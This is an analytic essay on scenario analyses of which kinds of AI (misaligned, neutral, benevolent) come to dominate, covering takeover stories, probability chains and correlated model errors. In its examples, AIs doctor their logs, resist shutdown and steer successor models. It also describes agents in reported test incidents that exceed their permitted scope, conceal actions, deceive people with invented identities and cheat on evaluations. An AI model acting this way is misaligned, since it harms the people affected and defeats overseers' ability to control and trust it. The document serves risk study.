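# Which kinds of AI come to dominate: how scenario analyses weigh futures with misaligned, neutral and benevolent agents

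## The question and its terms

In the coming years, companies and governments may run many highly capable AI systems, built by different developers and with different aims. Some may pursue goals their makers never wanted. Others may do only the work people give them, and still others may look after people's interests, against rival AIs if necessary. One kind dominates if it ends up with most of the money, computing capacity and political influence, and so decides what happens afterwards.

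Most older writing dealt with a simpler case, in which a single AI takes control of the world. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, describes an "intermediate scenario" in which some AIs serve human interests while others ignore them or work against them. Wu criticizes earlier work for neglecting futures with multiple AIs. In the intermediate scenario, people ally with whichever AIs will support them, which need not be fully aligned.

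### Misaligned, neutral and benevolent agents

A **misaligned agent** is an AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, whether or not it is malicious. A clear example is Agent-4 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional story of an AI race by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Agent-4 is the best AI researcher at the leading American company. It has formed long-term goals that conflict with its developers' goals, and it uses its research role to steer the next generation of models towards its own.

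A **neutral agent** carries out the task someone gives it and has no lasting aim for or against human interests. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario with millions of such assistants. When an engineer asks for a bridge that can safely cross a certain river, the assistant designs one. If something goes wrong, it is because the AI misread the request, and the engineer corrects it.

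A **benevolent agent**, which many authors call an aligned one, reliably acts for the people it serves and would help protect them from other AIs. The candidate in the AI Futures story is Elara-3, a rival company's model. The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other, and Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Elara-3 is still only a candidate because an AI's kind depends on its aims, which the people in the story cannot see directly and must infer from its behaviour. Agent-4 has doctored its own logs and does its best to make Elara-3 look suspicious, and the human scientists find the results ambiguous.

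Some cases are hard to classify. *Tales of takeover* describes AutoGPT, a program that turned the language model GPT-4 into a crude agent by asking it for a plan and then feeding each step back to it as a new request. One user gave a copy, called ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying the world. It searched the web for nuclear weapons, made no progress, and turned to gathering Twitter followers. ChaosGPT was a neutral agent with a malicious user, since the goal came from the person. The essay treats such pranks as less worrying than AIs that are built with good intentions but interpret their goals in odd ways.

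Other writers classify AIs differently. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) contrasts malicious AI agents with altruistic ones, which leaves no obvious place for neutral agents such as the assistant that designs bridges. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes a middle category: of all possible intelligences, "some are benevolent, some are neutral, and others are malicious". The survey also reports the suggestion that, since only a small subset of AIs would be strictly malevolent, developers might get a neutral or beneficial superintelligence by pure luck.

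That hope depends heavily on where one draws the line between dangerous and harmless AI. If only ill will makes an AI dangerous, then an AI that cares nothing for people and has vast plans of its own counts as harmless, and so, probably, do most randomly chosen minds. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the standard reason for doubting that such an AI is harmless. Power and resources raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal, so an AI with almost any such goal has a reason to gather them. Once it dominates humanity, it can achieve its goal "no matter whether humans like it", and nobody can interfere. This argument doesn't require the AI to hate people or to have inner experience. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

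*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a mild case of AI that is indifferent to people. In one ending, long training in formal reasoning has given many AIs their own drive to solve mathematical problems, and the resources they devote to this occasionally conflict with human needs. These AIs wish nobody harm, but if they used most of the world's electricity for mathematics, the people who lost their supply would be no better off than if the AIs were malicious. An AI that is indifferent to people but pursues large aims of its own therefore counts as misaligned here, and "neutral" means an AI with no such standing aims.

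Misalignment describes an AI's aims but does not settle what the AI will do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats "misaligned" and "acquisitive" as separate properties. It models a superintelligence that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humanity, and that must choose between trading with people and stealing from them. The paper argues that even then, catastrophe is not inevitable.

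### Chances across futures and shares within one

Questions like "how likely is aligned AI?" can refer to two different distributions. The first assigns probabilities to possible futures. The second, which can be called the **mix**, is the share of AI agents within a single future that are misaligned, neutral or benevolent, weighted by the resources each kind controls.

In a set of ten equally likely futures, each with 1,000 AIs of equal resources, "a 10% chance that AI is aligned" may mean that all the AIs are aligned in one future and none are in the other nine. "10% of AIs are aligned" means that every future contains 100 aligned AIs. The average aligned share is 0.1 in both cases, but its variance across futures is 0.09 in the first and zero in the second.

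Under all-or-nothing odds, people have no machine allies in nine futures out of ten and face no hostile machines in the tenth. In the mixed picture, they always have allies, but those allies are outnumbered nine to one, so much depends on what a tenth of the power can achieve. Effort spent on helping a friendly minority hold its own might be decisive in a mixed world but would be wasted under all-or-nothing odds.

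Which picture is more accurate depends on how alike the AIs are. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post that *Homogeneity* quotes, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks whether the AIs in use will all be equally aligned or misaligned, "or some aligned and others misaligned." He argues that if the systems are alike, the alignment of the first advanced one is highly likely to determine, or at least closely track, the alignment of those that follow.

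*Tales of takeover* supposes that three to ten companies will train the large models, and that all copies of one company's model may share the same values. An illustrative case has five such models of equal weight, each with a 10% chance of being aligned. If the five chances are independent, the probability that at least one model is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five companies rely on one training method that either works or fails for everyone, the probability is 10%. The difference comes entirely from how correlated the models' outcomes are, which the 10% figure alone doesn't show.

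Published statements about risk mostly concern how likely different futures are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that the evidence makes it hard to justify great confidence either that the existential risk from power-seeking, misaligned AI is large or that there is none. Someone could accept this and still have no view on how many of the AIs in any given future would seek power.

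Weighting AIs by their resources matters as much as counting them. In the AI Futures Project story, the President uses emergency powers to sell most of the leading company's computing capacity to Elara-3's owner, after which more than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3. This shifts the mix sharply, although no AI has changed its aims. Agent-4 tries to gain share through numbers instead, by leaking copies of itself all over the internet, but the copies add little unless governments run them on national data centres.

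### Poles, takeoff and influence

In a **unipolar outcome**, one AI, or one group controlling it, holds decisive power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton, which Wu, following him, explains as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, takes "decisive" to mean having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents, which requires much more than being cleverer than each rival.

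A **multipolar outcome** is one in which several AIs or groups hold power and none can overrule the rest. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines it more loosely, as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Wu also requires that the AIs have different goals and that none can destroy or control another. A million copies of one model with the same values would still be a single pole.

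The number of poles and the kind of agent are separate matters. A singleton could be benevolent, and a multipolar world could consist entirely of misaligned AIs. A multipolar world can also become unipolar, and its original mix of agents can still affect the outcome. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Loss of control" ending, most advanced AIs are misaligned, each in its own way. They bargain for months and then jointly build one successor to pursue a weighted compromise among their goals. The successor spares a network of enclaves with a combined area the size of North America because a handful of the bargaining AIs had kept some empathy for people.

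Takahashi lists two further possibilities. In an "ecosystem" scenario, limits on performance stop any AI from reaching decisive advantage, and people come to depend on a web of interlocking agents that, like the power grid, they cannot switch off. In an "upper-bound" scenario, AI never learns to operate without human instructions. All agents would then be neutral, so the question of which kind dominates would hardly arise.

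**Takeoff** is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The AI Futures Project sets its story in 2027 but expects many of the same dynamics if the events came in 2030 or 2035. It thinks the speed of takeoff shapes the story more than the date does. A fast takeoff can still be gradual. *Tales of takeover* builds on Tom Davidson's Compute-Centric Framework (CCF), in which progress is continuous and no single model can seize the technological frontier, but the dramatic part of the change still takes only three or four years.

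Making an AI safe may make it slower or less capable, and this **alignment cost** affects which AIs people choose to build and run. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance, and describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning a system removes all of its performance. Elara-3's makers face a cost between these extremes. For a while they keep their model's reasoning in readable text so they can monitor it, and the inefficiency sets them back in the race despite their advantage in computing capacity.

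The last term, **flexible influence**, means power, such as money, computing capacity or trust, that its holder can later use for many different ends. A data centre gives its owner flexible influence, unlike a warehouse of finished paperclips. The term comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), where he asks whether people could capture as much of this influence as an unaligned AI with similar resources. It is useful because AIs with very different final goals may all want the same flexible things first, so one can compare how much influence they have long before anyone knows what they will do with it.

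### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario analysis works out how the future could unfold from a stated set of assumptions. The term has a settled meaning in climate research. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as coherent and plausible accounts of a possible future, "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". Forecasts instead give the outcomes their makers consider most likely. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, the assumptions in a scenario concern driving forces, such as prices or the rate of technological change.

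Several AI scenario analyses explore possible futures without predicting which will occur. The Centre for Future Generations aims to clarify how assumptions lead to different policy problems "rather than predicting a single outcome". Its five scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many develop advanced AI. Each scenario then splits into two endings. The mix of agents emerges within the stories and is not one of the two main variables. Takahashi also looks for the points where futures diverge and does not claim to predict which will happen.

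The AI Futures Project treats its scenario more like an experiment, changing two "independent variables" from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The leading company now has two close domestic rivals, and its misaligned AI resists being shut down. The new scenario also changes a few smaller assumptions, such as making alignment slightly easier, so the two main changes may not account for every difference in the plot.

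*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, offered as its writers' "best guess" and informed by trend extrapolation and wargames. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, but it was not their median estimate. A reader who takes such a story as a plain prediction will credit it with more confidence than its writers had. A coherent story can also be improbable, since every added detail is another chance to be wrong.

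These works most often use competition, control and coordination to explain why one kind of agent gains on another. Competition is the pressure on firms and states to adopt whatever AI works best against their rivals. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), expects the AIs that win this competition to be deceptive and power-seeking. Control is people's ability to inspect, restrict and shut down the AIs they run, as the US government does with Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project story. Coordination includes agreements among people, such as a treaty to slow development, and among AIs. For example, after Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4, that copy and the misaligned Chinese model Deep-1 merge so that neither can betray the other.

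## How the possible futures are listed and given probabilities

Writers on AI list possible futures in three main ways. Some sort existing stories by a few variables, others draw a tree of events that may or may not happen, and others generate every combination of a longer list of factors and discard most of them. Only some of these writers then assign probabilities to the futures.

### Sorting takeover stories by a few variables

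In an AI takeover, AIs whose goals are undesirable by human standards come to make the most important decisions about the future. The best-known takeover stories differ in whether AI abilities jump suddenly or grow gradually, whether one AI or many take over, and what the AIs are trying to achieve.

An AI can acquire undesirable goals in two ways. In outer misalignment, developers train it on an objective that fails to capture what they want, and the AI adopts that objective. In inner misalignment, the AI picks up a different goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown.

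The oldest of these stories, often called "brain in a box", is the one most readers remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Andrew Critch wrote "Flash economy" and "Production web". Paul Christiano wrote the two-part "What failure looks like" and "Another (outer) alignment failure story", and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage".

| Story | Growth in ability | Who takes over | What the AIs pursue |
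|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One AI | A badly chosen objective, or a goal picked up in training |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Several AIs | Production and trade, each in its own industry |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many AIs | Measures of success, such as fewer reported crimes |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many AIs | A world that looks good to human judges |
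| Production web | Gradual | Many AIs | Maximum output |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many AIs | Goals picked up in training |
| Soft takeoff | Gradual | One AI | A badly chosen objective, or a goal picked up in training |

The AIs' goals affect how soon people lose the ability to recover. An AI that must keep a wide range of measures looking good has to become very capable before it can fake them all, but one that only maximizes output can start using up drinking water and oxygen as soon as nobody can stop it.

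All seven stories are takeover stories, so they all end with misaligned AIs in charge. None covers a future in which benevolent AIs hold off misaligned ones. It would help to describe such a future by how alike the AIs are and whether they cooperate or fight, but these two extra variables aren't needed to tell the seven stories apart.

### Branching trees

A tree starts from the present and splits wherever an important event may or may not occur, so it can include good futures as well as bad ones. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a tree with four splits. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Their four probabilities are:

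- **p₁**, that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people;
- **p₂**, that this AI then takes over, making the most important decisions without people being able to interfere;
- **p₃**, that the AI in charge has goals that conflict with long-run human flourishing;
- **p₄**, that an AI with good goals is not corrigible, which here means that its goals do not stay good as it learns new facts and improves itself.

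Two paths lead to doom. Either the AI is misaligned when it takes over, or it starts out aligned and goes wrong later:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the first path has a probability of 0.125 and the second 0.0625, for a total of about 19%. The second path covers the case where a benevolent agent stops being benevolent. For example, an AI might run the economy well for years while a pollutant builds up, then resist changing its plans once the danger becomes clear.

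Growiec and Prettner also give several sets of illustrative values, chosen to match the published estimates of well-known people. They warn that the values are their own and that nobody should attribute them to those people. The table below shows three of these sets, with the probabilities of the other branches also multiplied out.

| Values of p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | It arrives but does not take over | It takes over and stays aligned | Doom |
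|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

The three doom figures are within five percentage points of each other, but with the second set of values people most likely keep control of very capable AI, while with the third they most likely live under a benevolent AI that they cannot overrule. We can therefore infer little from someone's p(doom) about which kind of agent they expect to dominate.

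The tree also treats transformative AI as a single agent that is either aligned or not. Growiec and Prettner argue that because software can run on all available hardware at once, small differences between AIs would probably compound until one dominated the rest. If they are wrong, the tree needs another branch for worlds in which aligned and misaligned AIs both hold power.

Takahashi draws a tree of scenarios without probabilities, and its splits depend on technical and physical limits. The upper-bound scenario follows if engineers can build neither an AI that acts without instructions nor one that improves itself until it can do so.

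A singleton has to overcome every limit on the list, one of which is energy. Takahashi puts the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature at about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, several thousand times more. An affordable machine that computes as much as a human brain is therefore physically possible, but computing far more than that on conventional computers would take a great deal of energy. Another limit is the speed of light, since an AI spread over many sites can react only as fast as signals travel between them.

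Takahashi suggests that the split between the multipolar and singleton scenarios may depend on whether designers can limit AIs' tendency to acquire resources. It could also depend on chance, if an AI gained a temporary lead by luck and made it permanent before its rivals caught up. None of these splits concerns the kind of agent that ends up with power.

### Combining many factors

The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash, for instance, because it matters mainly by making other things more likely, such as an international agreement. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AIs become.

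Each of the nine remaining factors is a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. A third is whether anyone knows a method that makes AIs share their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the AIs' work.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Generating all the combinations and then removing the unhelpful ones is called morphological analysis. For example, the team ruled out a state-led arms race in a world where AI cannot speed up AI research, because governments would then have little reason to treat AI as a national security priority. That rule alone removes 128 combinations. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and asked 20 experts for criticism.

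The experts changed some of the results. The team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict, but some experts suggested that a long standoff was also possible, so the final version includes both endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the full set of five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

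The Centre considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided instead to help policymakers think through each one. Readers cannot work out the likelihoods by counting endings, because the team removed some combinations that it considered plausible. For instance, it left out scenarios in which powerful models are freely downloadable but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers. Bad endings may therefore make up a larger share of the set than their likelihood justifies.

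This method also describes the world as a whole better than it describes the agents in it. The question about alignment has one answer for all AIs, though one company might know how to align its models while another does not. The stories supply some of the missing detail. In one ending of Plateau, a research collective strips the safeguards from a downloadable model, and criminals use the altered versions to attack companies and local governments. Other firms then sell more powerful AIs that specialize in cyber defence. The AIs on both sides are essentially neutral agents, and the harm comes from the people using them.

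The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a more recent set of five scenarios, meant to help officials test policies. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the set is based on "critical uncertainties", factors that are both very important and very uncertain. In the Take-Off scenario, AIs have picked up hidden goals during training, control critical systems and can coordinate with one another. This is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the set has no example of AIs that are equally capable and well aligned, although high capability does not rule out good alignment.

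Wu's list for worlds with several rival AIs is much simpler, with a worst case, a best case and an intermediate one. In the worst case, the AIs enslave people while they are useful and ignore or eliminate them afterwards. Wu still thinks extinction is less likely than under a single hostile AI, since one AI might block another's plan to exterminate people if it expected its rival to benefit more. In the best case, all the AIs want to help. If one misunderstands what people mean by happiness and starts drugging them, the others can stop it.

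Wu's intermediate case is one of the few direct descriptions of a mixed population of AIs. In it, people fight hostile AIs with the help of supportive ones and try to convert the AIs that only partly serve human interests. Wu doesn't give a probability for this case or say how strong the supportive AIs would have to be. Wu prefers it to rule by one AI partly because having a choice is better than having none, but that doesn't indicate whether people would win.

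### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk step by step is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It estimates the chance that "advanced, planning, strategically aware" (APS) systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. APS systems are AIs that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as science or military strategy. By an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

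The estimate has six steps. Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
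| Some deployed ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a reason for each number. He puts an 80% probability on strong incentives to build AI systems with planning and strategic awareness, because these abilities seem useful for many tasks that people want done. The other 20% mostly covers worlds in which collections of specialized tools do those tasks instead, and such tools would be neutral agents.

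He finds the third step hard to judge. Training rewards good behaviour without directly controlling the goals behind it, but testing may reveal many problems before release, and companies have reasons not to deploy dangerous products. On the fifth step, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of disempowering humanity.

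His figures also imply a probability that the chain breaks at each point. There is a 31% chance that APS systems arrive, with strong incentives to build them, but aligned ones are not much harder to build. There is about an 8% chance that misaligned AIs do over a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering humanity. Many of the mixed futures Wu has in mind would belong in these two groups, which a headline figure of 5% leaves out.

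In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the original six numbers in place. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would double the original result to 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for all the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

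Dependence between the steps is a likely source of error. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, and people often don't update their views enough. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the third, fourth and fifth steps have probabilities of 70%, 85% and 60% if it is hard, but 10%, 45% and 20% if it is easy. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, exactly Carlsmith's figures, but the correct probability for the whole chain is about 9%. Reaching the fourth step is strong evidence that alignment is hard, and someone who multiplies the averages ignores that evidence.

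The number of steps can also bias the answer. People are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total, but using very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and versions that describe things going well. All of them give about the same risk. He doubts that this removes much of the bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of his six steps. The agreement shows that his numbers are consistent, but it is only weak evidence that they are right.

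Any chain of this kind also leaves out other ways the same outcome could happen. An AI that lacks one of the three properties might seek power, or someone might build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith treats his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and Growiec and Prettner likewise exclude accidents and deliberate misuse.

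### What experts and forecasters estimate

A survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett suggests that these omissions matter. In 2020 they asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, the researchers gave 16% to a sudden takeover by one superintelligent AI. They gave 18% and 16% to the two parts of "What failure looks like", 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to everything else. (The rounded figures add up to 101%.)

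These percentages assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. Someone who accepts the survey's split would give a sudden takeover by one AI a 1.6% chance if they put the overall risk at 10%, and an 8% chance if they put it at 50%. The split still helps check what a calculation covers. Respondents gave about a quarter of the probability to war and misuse, which Carlsmith leaves out, as do Growiec and Prettner. Some of those catastrophes might involve only neutral agents that did what their users told them.

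Growiec and Prettner collect public estimates of the overall risk, which range from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). These people may have different periods and outcomes in mind, so averaging their estimates would not produce a meaningful forecast.

Growiec and Prettner also cite a 2025 study by Field, who found two camps among AI experts. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and tends to give low odds of catastrophe, while the other sees it as an agent that people cannot control and gives high odds. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which kinds of AI people will build.

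Forecasts from the general public have a different weakness. In March 2026, the average estimate among users of the prediction website Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. The site rewards accurate predictions with points that nobody could collect after an extinction, so users have little reason to predict one. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a much higher estimate of about one in six for the total risk by 2100, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points.

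Carlsmith raises a similar concern about himself. He mostly discusses AI risk with people who already worry about it, and he chose to work on the subject because he was worried too. He tried to allow for this in his estimates but found it difficult. The respondents to the 2020 survey also worked on AI safety and governance, so the same caution applies to their answers.

### From the odds of an outcome to the mix of agents

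Nearly all these numbers are probabilities of an outcome and don't specify the mix of agents that leads to it. For example, Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that "some" APS systems seek power and do great damage. This can be true in a world with a few misaligned AIs among thousands of benevolent ones or in one where every AI is misaligned.

The difference would strongly affect the next step, which is whether the AIs' power-seeking disempowers humanity. Suppose that half of the worlds that reach this point contain only a few misaligned AIs, with a 10% chance of disempowering humanity. In the other half, most AIs are misaligned and the chance is 70%. The average is 40%, which matches Carlsmith's figure. His final estimate would fall from 5.1% to about 1.3% if all of these worlds had only a few misaligned AIs, and rise to about 9% if most AIs were misaligned in all of them. These shares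 are invented, since none of the estimates above includes a probability for them.

Carlsmith briefly considers a world in which people share power with misaligned AIs. This could happen if an AI had made so many copies of itself that removing them all would mean shutting down the internet. He doubts that this would last, because AIs with long-term goals would continue to have reasons and opportunities to seek more power. But he does not analyse these cases in depth or give them a separate place in his calculation.

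## The starting mix: what kinds of agent get built

Those estimates don't give the share of each kind of agent. These shares start to form before AIs compete with each other, and they depend on how many developers build advanced AI separately, how similar their training methods are, and how many copies of its AI each developer runs.

### Developers, methods and copies

Copies of a trained model run from the same large file of numbers, called weights, and have the same dispositions. If training gave the model a hidden aim, all of its copies have that aim, so a million copies are closer to one random draw than to a million independent ones. The mix still depends on how many copies of each model are running. If one developer in ten builds an aligned model, but that developer runs 400,000 of the world's million equally powerful AIs, the aligned share is 40%.

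The earlier calculation for five models also works for ten developers, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned system, if we assume every system is either aligned or misaligned. If the developers' results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one method works for all of them or for none, the chance stays at 10%.

| | Independent results | Fully shared result |
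|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned system | 65% | 10% |
| At least one misaligned system | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| Both kinds in the same world | 65% | 0% |
| Average number of aligned systems | 1 | 1 |

Variety makes it less likely that all systems turn out the same, so it raises the chance of getting at least one aligned system and the chance of getting at least one misaligned system. It doesn't change the average number of aligned systems. If each developer instead had a 90% chance of success, the chance of at least one misaligned system would be 65% if their results were independent and 10% if they all succeeded or failed together. Whether variety is good therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is, and partly on whether one aligned system can protect people or one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe.

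Including neutral agents sharpens the contrast between shared and independent results. In an example with ten developers, each has a 10% chance of building an aligned system, a 60% chance of a neutral one and a 30% chance of a misaligned one. If all the developers get the same result, there is a 60% chance that every system is neutral. If their results are independent, that chance falls to 0.6%, and there is a 63% chance that aligned and misaligned systems coexist.

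Real developers probably fall between these extremes. If the ten companies each adapt one of three base models, and the base model determines whether a system is aligned, the chance of at least one aligned system is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Under a standard statistical formula, if any two developers' results have a correlation of r, the aligned share among n developers is as predictable as it would be among n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten developers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of developers is equivalent to more than two.

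High training costs lead developers to build similar models. Training an advanced model costs far more than running a copy, so most organizations will license or adapt an existing one. Those that train their own have good reason to follow a method that has already worked, since a failed training run is expensive. In the AI Futures Project story, Chinese government hackers steal an American model, and the leading Chinese company adapts it for release under the name Deep-1. The four companies in the race at that point have only three separate starting models between them.

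Fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular job, could restore some variety. If it changes a model's aims, two products built on the same base model could differ in alignment. If it only helps a general system work out which task to do, both products keep the base model's aims. Nobody has settled which is closer to the truth for highly capable systems.

### How similar current models are

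Nobody has measured how strongly success at alignment is correlated across developers. Researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistake, which is easier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a public leaderboard on which 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more possible answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

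Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using another measure of similarity and finds it stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

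Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. An applicant's chance of getting at least one interview was then about the same as with between five and six employers ranking independently. Some of this agreement between models is justified, since several may correctly rate the same person as unsuited to the job.

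*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer or other decision-maker and yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. AI developers could face the same problem if each adopts the best-known alignment method.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests the causes include overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures. These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction even if the forecasters reasoned separately.

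A better test would measure which pairs of models fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and used file compression to compare them in pairs. Two answers share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

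Pairs with fewer shared patterns failed together less often. On a scale where zero means no more agreement than chance, shared error averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Sorting the pairs by the meaning of their answers instead showed almost no difference between the groups (0.141 against 0.139). Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than they would by chance, so using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent failures.

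All of these studies concern wrong answers or poor judgements. Two models could make the same mistakes in chemistry while only one of them deceives its users. Records of how AI agents behave are more relevant to alignment, and they suggest larger differences between models.

### Misconduct by current agents

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that some AI agents it was testing on a cybersecurity challenge had taken harmful action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

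| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between 21% and 3% is large, but the runs were not fully independent. Most of the actions came from one long stretch of activity by a single agent, and some agents reused material that an earlier one had left online. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade someone to accept harmful code. A person refused the code, and AISI has found no harm from the attempt.

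The conditions also made misconduct more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved with adequate instructions too, so faulty instructions don't explain all the misconduct.

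METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, has gathered evidence from more settings. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted scope and tried to conceal something. Five involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but none involved an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing the logs.

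These counts can't be turned into rates for each model. Anthropic's published safety documents supplied 21 of the incidents, including 13 that involved Mythos Preview, while an OpenAI blog post supplied three. A company that publishes more about its models' misconduct will look worse in such a list. METR took another 18 cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. It cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Companies could also withdraw from the exercise without public notice.

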